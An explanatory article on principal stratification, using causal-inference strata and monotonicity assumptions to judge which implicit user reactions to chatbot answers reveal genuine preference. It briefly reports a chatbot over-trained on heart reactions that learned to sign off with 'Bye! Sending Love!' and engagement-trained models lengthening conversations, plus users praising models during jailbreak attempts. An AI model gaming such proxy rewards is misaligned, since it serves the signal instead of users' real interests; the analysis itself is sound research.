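# Principal stratification and which user reactions reveal genuine preference

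## User reactions, hidden preferences and potential outcomes

Principal stratification is a method of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what would happen under different choices. It groups cases by how each would respond to either of two treatments, although each case receives only one. Statisticians developed it for medical trials in which some patients don't take their assigned treatment. Researchers have recently applied it to training AI chatbots. People copy, share, rate or ignore a chatbot's answers, and developers want to use these reactions to learn which answers people prefer. However, some people would react the same way to a good answer and a bad one, so their reactions carry no information about quality.

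### Learning preferences from what users do

Developers usually fit a chatbot to human wishes in two stages. They first train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and predicts, as a number, how much people prefer that answer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This second stage raises the score even where it doesn't match what people prefer, so the chatbot picks up the reward model's errors.

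Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, in which a person reads a question x with two answers, y and y′, and picks one. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) starts from a formula in which the probability of picking y is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being picked, and if y leads by 2, its chance rises to about 88 per cent.

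Comparisons of this kind interrupt people and cost money. Implicit feedback, meaning what users do with an answer as they use it, collects in the logs without extra work. This is its main appeal for Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), a team at Meta, give a further reason in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They argue that the judgements of paid annotators, who follow written guidelines, may not match the priorities of ordinary users.

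Users of Meta's assistant can attach a heart, the "Love reaction", to a message by holding a finger on it. About one message in a thousand receives one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart, using a million examples in which they had raised the share of hearts to 10 per cent. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts, and a version trained with a heavy weight on the score collected 28 per cent more hearts than the baseline. The score predicts hearts well, but Han and colleagues caution that hearts are only a proxy for satisfaction.

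Nearly every answer in such a log lacks a reaction, which is hard to interpret because a user may be entirely satisfied with an answer and still not copy it. Wang and colleagues point out that copying also varies with the task. People copy good answers to factual questions into their documents, but they rarely copy anything from open conversation, even when they enjoy it. A developer who counts every uncopied answer as bad will therefore underrate good conversation in particular.

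A reaction that does occur can also be ambiguous. A user might paste every answer into a notes file before reading it, or copy faulty code to ask a colleague what is wrong with it. At Meta, heart reactions clustered in personal and emotional conversations, where users often gave them to say goodbye. Han and colleagues report that too much training on these reactions led the chatbot to end its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!".

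Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied another kind of implicit feedback: the thanks, complaints and rephrased requests in a user's next message. Praise was rare in both of the public collections of chatbot conversations they used. In LMSYS, where people come mostly to test models, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than randomly chosen ones. Many were attempts to persuade the model to ignore its safety rules, and the users praised it to keep it going. In WildChat, whose users brought everyday tasks, the requests that led to praise had the highest quality of all. These findings are about requests and apply only indirectly to answers, but they make it hard to treat all praise as a sign of quality. Wang and colleagues nevertheless base their method, ImplicitRM, on the premise that nobody copies an answer they dislike.

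### One question, two answers

A user asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula, and the chatbot could return one that works or one that gives an error on some rows. R(1) is the user's reaction if the chatbot shows the working formula, and R(0) is the reaction if it shows the faulty one. Each equals 1 if the user copies the formula and 0 if not. Statisticians call these two possible reactions potential outcomes, and the notation goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923. The difference R(1) − R(0) is the effect of the formula's quality on whether this user copies it.

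The chatbot shows only one of the answers. If Z = 1 stands for the working formula and Z = 0 for the faulty one, the log records

R = Z·R(1) + (1 − Z)·R(0),

and the other potential reaction stays unknown. Suppose the user saw the working formula and copied it. Then R(1) = 1. But R(0) could be 0, if the user would have noticed the error, or 1, if the user copies whatever appears. The log entry looks the same either way, and only in the former case did the copy depend on quality.

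Showing the same person the other answer afterwards does not reveal how they would have reacted if they had seen it first. Ding (2023) illustrates this with aspirin in *A First Course in Causal Inference*. If a headache persisted yesterday without a pill and went away today with one, that proves little about the pill, since today's headache might have gone away by itself. The same person on two occasions counts as two units. Likewise, someone who has just copied a working formula doesn't need another. The unit of analysis is therefore a case, meaning one person with one question at one moment.

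The notation also assumes that a user's reaction does not depend on what other users saw, and that "the working formula" always refers to the same thing. The first assumption would fail if a colleague had already forwarded the answer to the user. The second fails if the formula sometimes comes with a long explanation and sometimes with none.

Randomisation makes it possible to estimate the average effect, even though individual effects stay hidden. If a coin flip decides which answer each user sees, the users who get the working formula resemble on average those who get the faulty one, including in their copying habits, so the difference between the two copying rates estimates the average of R(1) − R(0). Ding simulates 500 patients for whom a treatment does harm on average, by about half a point. A doctor who assigns the treatment by coin flip finds a difference of −0.55 between treated and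 untreated patients, close to the true average effect. If a "perfect doctor" instead knows each patient's effect and treats only those who will benefit, the difference is +2.17. Anyone who mistook that difference for the average effect would recommend a harmful treatment to everyone.

Ordinary chat logs somewhat resemble the perfect doctor's records, because users write their own questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other people do. A comparison across the whole log then confuses the effect of the jargon with the readers' taste for it. A company can avoid this by randomising. Meta assigned users at random to one of three versions of its chatbot, with at least a million prompts for each, so the differences in hearts between the groups measure the versions' effect, but only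 on hearts.

### Why the people who reacted are a misleading sample

Analysing only the users who reacted can bias a comparison even in a randomised experiment. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a better answer makes users more likely to return the next day, but looks only at those who copied the answer, assuming the rest were not paying attention. In this invented example, users are randomly split into two groups of 100 with the same make-up, and one group sees a good answer while the other sees a bad one. In each group, ten people copy any answer, and nine of those ten return whichever answer they saw. Another thirty copy only a good answer; 50 per cent of them return after a good answer and 40 per cent after a bad one. The remaining sixty never copy.

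Of the 40 users who copied the good answer, 24 (60 per cent) return. Of the 10 who copied the bad answer, 9 (90 per cent) return. The bad answer seems much better at bringing people back, although it made nobody more likely to return and thirty people less likely to.

The comparison is misleading because the answer affects who copies it. Thirty occasional copiers copied the good answer but would not have copied the bad one, and they return less often than habitual copiers do. In the notation above, the developer compared people with R(1) = 1 to people with R(0) = 1, and these are different sets of people unless quality changes no one's reaction. Trials in severe illness have the same problem with survival. As Ding explains, if a treatment keeps weaker patients alive, its survivors will be frailer than the control group's, so a comparison among survivors is biased against the treatment.

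### From non-compliance to principal strata

Principal stratification grew out of the problem of non-compliance, where patients in a randomised trial do not take the treatment they were assigned. In *Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials*, Seuc, Peregoudov and colleagues (2013) describe patients who would take the new drug whether they were in the treatment group or the control group, and others who would refuse it in either group. An analyst who compares everyone who took the drug with everyone who did not loses the benefit of randomisation, since the takers include patients who would take it under either assignment, and these patients may well be sicker or more careful about their health than the rest. Comparing patients by assignment keeps the benefit, but it measures the effect of being offered the drug. The offer does not change what the patients who would take the drug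 under either assignment do, and in this respect they resemble the user who copies every answer.

Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, showed what a trial of this kind can still estimate. They started with an instrument, a variable such as random assignment that changes who takes a treatment and is otherwise unconnected with the outcome. If the instrument moves some people into treatment and others out of it, the effects can cancel, and the measured difference can be zero even though the treatment helps everyone. Imbens and Angrist therefore added monotonicity, the condition that the instrument moves people in one direction only. This let them calculate the average effect for the people whose participation the instrument changes. One of their examples is the Vietnam-era draft lottery, which gives the effect of military service on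 earnings for men whose number in the draw decided whether they served.

Baker and Lindeman independently arrived at the same approach in the same year while studying epidural pain relief in labour, as Baker (2020) recounts in *Latent class instrumental variables and the monotonicity assumption*. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993) examined the conditions and what follows when they fail in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, a working paper that a statistics journal published in 1996. Baker cites this paper for the now common names compliers, always-takers, never-takers and defiers.

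Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin turned this into a general framework in 2002. Many events that follow a treatment, such as taking the drug, surviving or finding a job, complicate the analysis of its effects. Frangakis and Rubin sorted people by the pair of values such an event would take under the two treatments, and each group with the same pair is called a principal stratum. The treatment cannot change that pair, just as it cannot change a patient's age, so a comparison within a stratum is between people of the same kind. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, applied the idea to trials where some patients die before anyone can measure their quality of life. In those trials, the effect on quality of life has a clear meaning only for patients who would live under either treatment. With a chatbot, the event is the user's reaction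 and the pair is R(1) and R(0), which gives four groups of users.

### Identifiable and testable

The log records only one of a case's two potential reactions, so its stratum cannot be observed directly, and any conclusion about strata depends on assumptions. A quantity is *identifiable* if the distribution of the observable data, together with the stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. Collecting more data of the same kind does not make a quantity identifiable. For example, a reward model's scores are not identifiable from comparisons between answers. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note.

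Whether an assumption is *testable* is a separate matter. It has a testable implication if the data must show some pattern whenever the assumption holds, so that the absence of the pattern refutes it. A small example keeps the two ideas apart:

- Suppose 30 per cent of readers copy an answer. Assume that dissatisfied readers never copy and that exactly half of the satisfied ones do; the share of satisfied readers is then identifiable, at 60 per cent.
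- The same 30 per cent would appear if 40 per cent of readers were satisfied and three quarters of them copied, so the log gives no means of checking the assumption against this rival.

A copying rate above 50 per cent would refute the assumption. It would also refute the weaker assumption that *at most* half of the satisfied readers copy, but the weaker assumption does not identify the share of satisfied readers. Under it, a copying rate of 30 per cent fits any share from 60 to 100 per cent.

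Imbens and Angrist wrote that data can show whether an instrument changes participation, but they called monotonicity "fundamentally untestable" and said it must be argued for in each application. They gave an example where the argument fails. Two officials screen applicants for a social programme, and one admits more people than the other. If they weigh several criteria differently, the more generous official will probably turn away some applicants whom the stricter one would have admitted.

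Data that do not identify a quantity may still limit its possible values. Ding analyses a trial of 861 patients with severe lung injury, in which 322 of 431 survived on a ventilator set to smaller breaths and 277 of 429 on the traditional setting. Among the survivors, 16.8 per cent of the first group and 21.3 per cent of the second could breathe unaided by day 28. But some in the first group were alive only because of the smaller breaths. If smaller breaths killed nobody who would have survived on the traditional setting, then among patients who would survive either way, their effect on the share breathing unaided by day 28 is between −17.6 and −1.9 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error widens this range to include zero. A bigger trial would estimate the two bounds more precisely but would not close the gap between them.

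A developer whose log shows whether users copied an answer, hearted it or did not react faces the same kind of gap. Some users copy every answer and others copy none, so their records would be the same if the chatbot had written something worse. The developer therefore needs to work out which users' reactions provide evidence about the quality of an answer.

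## Four groups of reactors and the monotonicity assumption

Suppose a developer has a better and a worse answer to each of many questions and shows every user one of the two at random. The user's potential reactions are R(1) to the better answer and R(0) to the worse one. These can form four pairs, each of which defines a principal stratum. Researchers in other fields use the same four groups under other names.

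| Principal stratum | R(1), better answer | R(0), worse answer | Name in trials with non-compliance | Name in advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-tracking reactor | 1 | 0 | complier | persuadable buyer |
| Always-reactor | 1 | 1 | always-taker | always buyer |
| Never-reactor | 0 | 0 | never-taker | never buyer |
| Contrarian reactor | 0 | 1 | defier | discouraged buyer |

*Pseudo-strata learning via maximizing misclassification reward* (Luo, Wu and Geng, 2025) studies advertising, where the treatment is showing someone an ad and the reaction is a purchase. Persuadable buyers purchase only if they see the ad, and discouraged buyers purchase only if they don't. An advertiser who knew which group each person was in would show the ad to persuadable buyers, keep it from discouraged buyers and usually save the cost of showing it to everyone else.

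A developer would use the groups differently from an advertiser. An always buyer's purchase still brings the advertiser money, but an always-reactor's copy gives a developer no information about quality, because the user would have copied a worse answer too. A contrarian reactor's copy is harmful because it counts in favour of the worse answer. An advertiser also has to decide whom to treat before anyone buys, while a developer chooses which reactions to train on after they happen and can use the reaction itself as a clue to the user's group.

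A user's group can change with the pair of answers being compared. For example, a user who glances over a translation before copying it into an email would copy only the better one if the worse one had obvious grammatical errors, and is then a quality-tracking reactor. If the worse translation is fluent but gets a date wrong, the same user would copy either one and is an always-reactor. A developer therefore cannot assume that the group shares for answers with obvious faults also hold for answers with hidden faults. The label "quality-tracking" fits only if quality alone, and not another feature such as length or layout, explains why the user copies one answer and not the other.

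The group also depends on the kind of reaction. Someone might copy only good translations but give a thumbs-up to every answer out of politeness. That case is quality-tracking for copying and always-reacting for rating. Han and colleagues list several reactions that a developer could train on, including thumbs up and down, staying in the conversation, the tone of the next message and returning the next day. Each would divide the same users differently. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that only 1 to 3 per cent of users give ratings, so nearly every case must be a never-reactor for ratings.

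Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowdworkers and tracked their gaze by webcam as they read chatbot answers on topics they didn't know well. Some read steadily to the end, some went back over earlier passages, and some barely read at all. A person who barely reads an answer can hardly react to its quality, but may still copy it. The answers came from widely used models and seldom had errors that these readers would notice. Reward models given only the text identified the preferred answer about 55 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. Adding the mouse and gaze records raised accuracy to 64 per cent, so at least some of these people behaved differently towards answers they preferred.

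### Deriving the shares from two copying rates

Write q for the share of quality-tracking reactors, a for always-reactors, n for never-reactors and c for contrarian reactors. The better answer gets copies from quality-tracking reactors and always-reactors, and the worse answer gets copies from always-reactors and contrarian reactors. Random assignment gives both sets of users the same mix of groups on average. The copying rates, p₁ for the better answer and p₀ for the worse one, are therefore

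p₁ = q + a

p₀ = a + c.

The four shares add up to 1, which leaves three of them free, and two equations cannot fix three unknowns.

Monotonicity supplies the missing equation. For copying, it is the assumption that R(1) ≥ R(0) in every case, so that anyone who would copy the worse answer would also copy the better one. There are then no contrarian reactors, and with c = 0 the shares are

a = p₀, q = p₁ − p₀, n = 1 − p₁.

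Suppose 1,000 users see the better answer and 300 of them copy it, while another 1,000 see the worse answer and 120 of them copy it. Under monotonicity, 12 per cent of cases are always-reactors, 18 per cent are quality-tracking reactors and 70 per cent are never-reactors.

| | Copies | Does not copy |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the better answer | 300: 180 quality-tracking, 120 always-reactors | 700: all never-reactors |
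| Sees the worse answer | 120: all always-reactors | 880: 180 quality-tracking, 700 never-reactors |

Two of the cells each contain only one group. Everybody who copied the worse answer is an always-reactor, and everybody who was shown the better one and did not copy it is a never-reactor. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), an analysis of a field experiment on Spotify, sorts listeners the same way. Those who played or followed a podcast without the treatment count as always-takers, and those who did neither despite the treatment count as never-takers.

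The 300 copies of the better answer come from two groups. Each copy has a 60 per cent chance (180/300) of coming from a quality-tracking reactor. The other 120 would have been made even if the user had seen the worse answer. A developer who assigns every copy to its most probable group will treat all 300 as quality-tracking and be wrong about those 120. Luo and colleagues report that sorting buyers by this rule loses advertisers revenue, and they improve on it by using what the buyers spend.

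*A First Course in Causal Inference* includes a vaccination experiment with similar rates. Researchers sent randomly chosen doctors a letter urging them to give flu shots to patients at risk. About 31 per cent of these doctors' patients got the shot, against 19 per cent of the other doctors' patients. If the letter stopped nobody from getting the shot, then 19 per cent of patients would have got it either way, 12 per cent only if their doctor received the letter, and 69 per cent in neither case. Among the vaccinated patients whose doctors received the letter, fewer than four in ten got the shot because of it.

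Ding and Lu (2016), in *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores*, distinguish monotonicity from strong monotonicity, under which nobody reacts to the worse answer. Every copy of the better answer would then come from a quality-tracking reactor. In a drug trial, strong monotonicity holds by design if patients in the control group cannot get the drug. But chatbot users can copy a bad answer, and the 120 copies of the worse answer in the example refute strong monotonicity there. Wang and colleagues assume that nobody copies an answer they dislike, which amounts to strong monotonicity when the user dislikes the worse answer.

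### Bounds without monotonicity

If contrarian reactors may exist, every cell of the table mixes two groups, as Jiang, Ding and Geng (2015), in *Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials*, set out for clinical trials. A user who copied the worse answer may be an always-reactor or a contrarian reactor, and a user who left the better answer uncopied may be a never-reactor or a contrarian reactor. The two copying rates still tie the shares together. In the example,

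a = 12% − c, q = 18% + c, n = 70% − c.

Since no share can be negative, c lies between 0 and 12 per cent, so the share of quality-tracking reactors is between 18 and 30 per cent. At the upper end there are no always-reactors, and every copy of the better answer comes from a quality-tracking reactor. Without monotonicity, the 60 per cent calculated earlier becomes a range from 60 to 100 per cent.

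Monotonicity gives the lowest value in that range, so a developer who only needs to know that *at least* 60 per cent of the copies of the better answer depended on its quality doesn't need the assumption. It matters much more for copies of the worse answer. Monotonicity implies that all 120 come from always-reactors and carry no information about quality, but without that assumption, anywhere from none to all of them may come from people who copied the answer because it was bad.

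In an ordinary log the developer doesn't know which answers are better. If a user was equally likely to see either answer in the example, 300 of every 420 copies are of the better one, so a copy raises the probability that the answer is the better one from 50 to 71 per cent. This figure depends only on the two copying rates, so it is the same for any possible share of contrarian reactors. The groups matter when the developer wants to weight some copies more than others or apply the figure to other users. Suppose monotonicity holds and a new set of users contains 24 per cent always-reactors instead of 12, with the same 18 per cent of quality-tracking reactors. The copying rates are then 42 and 24 per cent, and a copy raises the probability to only 64 per cent.

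Other assumptions can also identify the shares, but they give different answers. Luo and colleagues cite a result by Robins and Richardson that the shares are identifiable if the two potential reactions are independent. In the example, the share who would copy both answers is then 30 per cent × 12 per cent = 3.6 per cent. That leaves 26.4 per cent quality-tracking reactors and 8.4 per cent contrarian reactors, so the same data that gave 60 per cent under monotonicity now give 88 per cent. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) develops estimators under monotonicity and under a conditional independence assumption, and cautions that both assumptions may fail in practice.

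Full independence is hard to believe for copying, since people who copy out of habit would copy both answers. It is more credible to assume only that people who would copy the worse answer are at least as likely as other people to copy the better one. Under this weaker assumption, at least 3.6 per cent of cases are always-reactors and at most 8.4 per cent are contrarian reactors.

| Assumption | Contrarian reactors | Quality-tracking reactors | Copies of the better answer that come from quality-tracking reactors |
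|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 0% | 18% | 60% |
| Independent reactions | 8.4% | 26.4% | 88% |
| No negative correlation | 0–8.4% | 18–26.4% | 60–88% |
| None | 0–12% | 18–30% | 60–100% |

Information about the cases can narrow the range without any such assumption, an approach that Luo and colleagues trace to Kuroki and Cai. Suppose a fifth of the questions in the example are about spreadsheets, where users copy 90 per cent of the better answers and 40 per cent of the worse ones. The rest are open conversation, with rates of 15 and 5 per cent. The overall rates are still 30 and 12 per cent. At most 10 per cent of the spreadsheet cases are contrarian, because only 10 per cent of users there left the better answer uncopied. In conversation, at most 5 per cent are contrarian, because only 5 per cent of users copied the worse answer. Averaged over all questions, the maximum share of contrarian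 reactors falls from 12 to 6 per cent, and the range for copies of the better answer narrows to between 60 and 80 per cent.

### Probabilities of causation

Lawyers and epidemiologists face a similar problem when they ask whether an exposure caused a particular person's illness. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined three probabilities for such questions in 1999. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, derived the narrowest bounds that the data allow. For copying, the three probabilities are:

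- The *probability of necessity* is the probability that a user who saw the better answer and copied it would not have copied the worse one. In the example it is 60 per cent under monotonicity and between 60 and 100 per cent without it.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the probability that a user who saw the worse answer and did not copy it would have copied the better one. Under monotonicity it is 180/880, or about 20 per cent, and without it the upper limit is 34 per cent.
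- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is the share of quality-tracking reactors among all cases, 18 per cent under monotonicity and between 18 and 30 per cent without it. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes it as the probability that a randomly selected person is a "Responder".

A developer can use the probability of necessity to interpret a copy and the probability of sufficiency to interpret a missing copy. If monotonicity holds, about four fifths of the users in this example who did not copy the worse answer would not have copied the better one either, so most of the missing copies are not evidence against the worse answer.

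In a randomised experiment, Tian and Pearl's bounds on the share of quality-tracking reactors are

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ q ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

Dividing all three parts by p₁ gives the bounds on the probability of necessity, whose lower limit is 1 − p₀/p₁ when p₁ is larger than p₀. American courts have often held an exposure responsible for an illness if it more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl show that this practice is cautious if nothing else distorts the comparison between exposed and unexposed people, because more than doubling the risk puts the lower limit above 50 per cent, and the actual probability may be higher. In the copying example, the better answer multiplies the rate by 2.5, so the minimum is again 60 per cent.

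These bounds rely on random assignment. If the same 2,000 records came from an ordinary log, the difference between 30 and 12 per cent might reflect who asked which questions. The share of quality-tracking reactors could then be anything from 0 to 59 per cent. The upper limit is the share of records that fit such a reactor, which are the 300 where the better answer was copied and the 880 where the worse one was not. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Tian and Pearl found that monotonicity does not narrow any of these ranges when the only data are observational. It does set minimum shares for two other groups. Under monotonicity, the 120 records where the worse answer was copied must come from always-reactors, who therefore make up at least 6 per cent of all cases. The 700 where the better answer was not copied must come from never-reactors,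 who make up at least 35 per cent.

Combining an experiment with ordinary records can give narrower bounds than either alone. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the bounds further by using partial knowledge of what causes what to rule out some possible combinations of groups.

### When monotonicity is plausible

Monotonicity is a claim about every case, but the copying rates are averages. Rates of 30 and 12 per cent show that quality-tracking reactors outnumber contrarian reactors by 18 percentage points. That difference is the same whether 18 per cent of cases are quality-tracking and none contrarian, as monotonicity requires, or 30 per cent are quality-tracking and 12 per cent contrarian. A lower copying rate for the better answer would refute monotonicity, but Magnusson, Schmidli and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian inference for a principal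 stratum estimand to assess the treatment effect*, warn that failing to refute such an assumption does not make it true.

Monotonicity is easiest to defend when people copy for one purpose and quality has one dimension. Someone who needs a working formula gains nothing from a broken one, and if they would copy the broken one by mistake, they would presumably copy the working one too. Monotonicity is harder to defend when the answers differ in several ways. Expert reviewers may judge one answer better because it is more accurate, although it is also longer and drier, while a user in a hurry may copy only the short one. The reviewers and the user weigh the same criteria differently, like the two officials in Imbens and Angrist's example. Defining the better answer as the one this particular user prefers would make monotonicity easier to believe, but the developer would no longer know which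 answer is better and so could not calculate the two copying rates.

Some people copy a bad answer because it is bad, whether to mock it online, correct it in a document, or warn a colleague. They have no such reason to copy a good answer, so they are contrarian reactors. Contrarian reactions are probably more common when people share an answer than when they copy its text into their own work, because absurd answers entertain others.

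Users may also react strategically. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) models people who know that a platform learns from their clicks. In its example, a user who clicked on every film they liked would look to the platform like someone who clicks on anything, so they click only on horror films and get better recommendations. Such behavior breaks monotonicity if the same person clicks on a mediocre horror film to keep getting horror recommendations but ignores a comedy they would enjoy more. If they ignore both films, they are a never-reactor and monotonicity still holds. Chatbot users who expect the system to learn from their reactions have a similar reason to withhold some of them.

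Trials of colon cancer treatments suggest that monotonicity can fail even when a treatment works on average. Jiang, Ding and Geng combined ten such trials, where the event was staying free of the disease for three years. The treatment might have side effects that bring the disease back sooner in some patients. They assumed that patients in the same stratum have the same survival prospects in every trial, which let them estimate the strata without assuming monotonicity, and they concluded that monotonicity was untenable. Their conclusion depends on the assumption about survival prospects, which they could not test directly either.

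Contrarian cases, or defiers, also distort estimates of what happens later. In studies that follow Imbens and Angrist, the standard estimate is the average effect for compliers. de Chaisemartin (2017) explains that, if there are defiers, this estimate becomes a weighted difference between the effect for compliers and the effect for defiers, which can be very misleading. An earlier version of the paper mentions several studies that clearly had defiers. It also shows that the standard results hold almost unchanged under a much weaker condition than the absence of defiers. Kowalski, in *Counting Defiers*, instead tries to estimate the number of defiers by modelling the randomisation process.

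### Thumbs-down, regenerating and staying in the conversation

A thumbs-down or a click on "regenerate", which asks the chatbot for another attempt, usually follows a worse answer. Users whose clicks depend on quality click after the worse answer but not after the better one, so they have R(1) = 0 and R(0) = 1, which for copying is the contrarian pair. A developer who applied ordinary monotonicity to these clicks would assume that the most informative users do not exist. The assumption must be reversed to R(1) ≤ R(0), which means that anyone who would click after the better answer would also click after the worse one.

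Magnusson and colleagues use this reversed assumption in a 1,651-patient trial of siponimod, a multiple sclerosis drug. The event is a relapse, which they assume the drug can prevent but never cause. Patients who would relapse with or without the drug are "doomed", those who would relapse in neither case are "immune", and those who would relapse only without it are "benefiters". The relapse rate among treated patients gives the share of the doomed, the share of placebo patients who stay relapse-free gives the share of the immune, and the benefiters make up the rest.

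The same steps work for regenerating. Suppose 10 per cent of users regenerate the better answer and 25 per cent regenerate the worse one. Then 10 per cent would regenerate either answer, 75 per cent would regenerate neither, and 15 per cent would regenerate only the worse one. Of the users who regenerate the worse answer, 15 in 25 do so because of its quality. The developer can also record the reaction as "kept the answer", with rates of 90 and 75 per cent, and apply monotonicity in its usual direction.

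*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes reward models trained on such clicks. A model trained on 12 million examples to predict whether the user would retry a message lengthened the average conversation by about 21 per cent. One that predicted whether the conversation would continue lengthened it by about 51 per cent. Both signals can help keep people talking, but longer conversations don't necessarily mean better answers.

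The reversed assumption can also fail. In an example from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a user asks for 20 themes for a summer camp, then for 20 more creative ones, and then for "20 more". The paper classifies the last request as a re-attempt without feedback. The user may have disliked the ideas, or liked them and wanted a longer list. Someone who asks for more only when the first ideas are good breaks the reversed assumption.

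Users' written comments are also ambiguous unless the developer reads them. *WildFeedback* (2024) examined 148,715 conversations with more than one exchange, using criteria that GPT-4 helped write. It found signs of dissatisfaction in 13,582 of them and signs of satisfaction in 5,447. A developer who counted every comment on an answer as approval would usually be wrong.

Monotonicity may not hold in either direction for staying in the conversation, because a better answer may make some users stay and others leave. A short, complete answer can end a conversation that a poor one would have prolonged by making the user ask again. A good answer can also prompt further questions, and a bad one can make the user give up. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) gives such abandonment as a reason implicit feedback is harder to use with these systems. *Using LLMs to Investigate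 Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (2024) found that people send follow-up messages to a conversational search engine for many reasons, including asking for its opinion and commenting on its answers.

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested chatbots that use signals of longer conversation to choose their replies. Human judges rated the chatbot using one such signal 12 points above the baseline, so longer conversations went with better replies to some extent. But these signals also tended to produce more replies that the judges found controversial or unfriendly.

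When a better answer can make some users stay and others leave, a developer can infer little even from equal rates of staying. Suppose 40 per cent of users stay after the better answer and 40 per cent stay after the worse one. Quality may make no difference to anyone, or 40 per cent may stay only after the better answer and another 40 per cent only after the worse one, in which case quality determines whether four out of five users stay.

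## The exclusion assumption: what may move a reaction besides quality

Random assignment makes two groups of users comparable, and monotonicity rules out contrarian reactors, but neither guarantees that people reacted because of quality. Suppose the better answer in the copying example was also twice as long as the worse one. Showing one answer instead of the other still caused the gap between 30 and 12 per cent, but part of that gap may be due to length. To attribute all 18 percentage points to quality, the developer needs an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that a variable affects an outcome only through one stated route. Here, it means that the choice of answer affects copying only through quality.

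Developers rely on exclusion in two kinds of experiment. If they randomise which answer people see, the answers must not differ in anything besides quality that affects reactions. If they randomise who is invited to rate an answer, the invitation can change whether people rate it but must not change what they think of it.

### Answers that differ in more than quality

Suppose 5 of the 18 points come from length and only 13 from quality. A developer could discover this by showing a third group of users the worse answer padded to the length of the better one. If 17 per cent of them copy it, length raised the rate from 12 to 17 per cent and quality from 17 to 30. Assume also that neither extra length nor better quality stops anyone from copying. Then only 130 of the 300 copies of the better answer depended on its quality, or 43 per cent rather than the 60 per cent calculated earlier.

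The estimated effect of quality can depend on the length of the answers compared. If a fourth group sees the better answer cut to the length of the worse one and 22 per cent copy it, quality raises the copy rate by 10 percentage points between short answers and 13 between long ones. Flattery and layout raise the same problem as length. Some features are also hard to separate from quality, since a complete answer is rarely succinct, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out. The developer then has to decide whether the extra length is part of what makes the answer better or a separate reason users copy it.

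A reward model can fail to distinguish two features that usually occur together, and a test on data like its training data may not reveal this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on a public dataset that scores each answer for truthfulness and for following instructions. They chose the winner of each comparison with a formula that gave three quarters of the weight to following instructions. They then varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data, which is 0.63 in the full dataset, and tested the models on new pairs where it was negative. Accuracy on these pairs was 64.5 per cent after training with no correlation and 57.8 per cent after training with a correlation of 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent.

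One remedy is to discard unsuitable pairs of answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before training on a pair, the team checked how much the two answers differed in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to score answers by these features.

Another remedy is to make the worse answer from the better one by changing as little as possible. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model insert errors into good answers. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database becomes a command to delete every account. The two commands look much the same, so a difference in reactions could hardly come from tone or layout. A developer could not show real users such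 a destructive command, but could use harmless errors in the same way. The method works best where answers can be plainly wrong. Annotators who checked a sample found that 92 per cent of the altered answers to technical questions were invalid, but only 59 per cent of the altered creative writing.

### Inviting people to rate

Few users rate answers unprompted, and those who do may not be typical. A developer can learn about some of the others by inviting a random half of users to rate. In an invented example, 5 per cent of uninvited users rate an answer, and 80 per cent of their ratings are positive. Among invited users, 25 per cent rate it, and 56 per cent of their ratings are positive.

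| | 1,000 users without an invitation | 1,000 users with an invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive rating | 40 | 140 |
| Negative rating | 10 | 110 |
| No rating | 950 | 750 |

The two percentages describe different sets of people, so the fall from 80 to 56 per cent does not mean that the invitation made anyone less satisfied. In *Principal Stratum Strategy*, Bornkamp, Rufibach and colleagues (2021) call this kind of comparison "breaking the randomization".

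Monotonicity and exclusion let us separate the people behind the 250 ratings by whether they needed the invitation to rate. Monotonicity means that the invitation stops nobody from rating. Since the coin flip makes the invited and uninvited groups alike, about 50 of the invited users would have rated without an invitation. Exclusion means that the invitation does not change their ratings, so about 40 of those 50 are positive. That leaves about 200 people who rate only when invited, and about 100 of their ratings are positive. So about half of them are satisfied, compared with four fifths of those who would have rated anyway.

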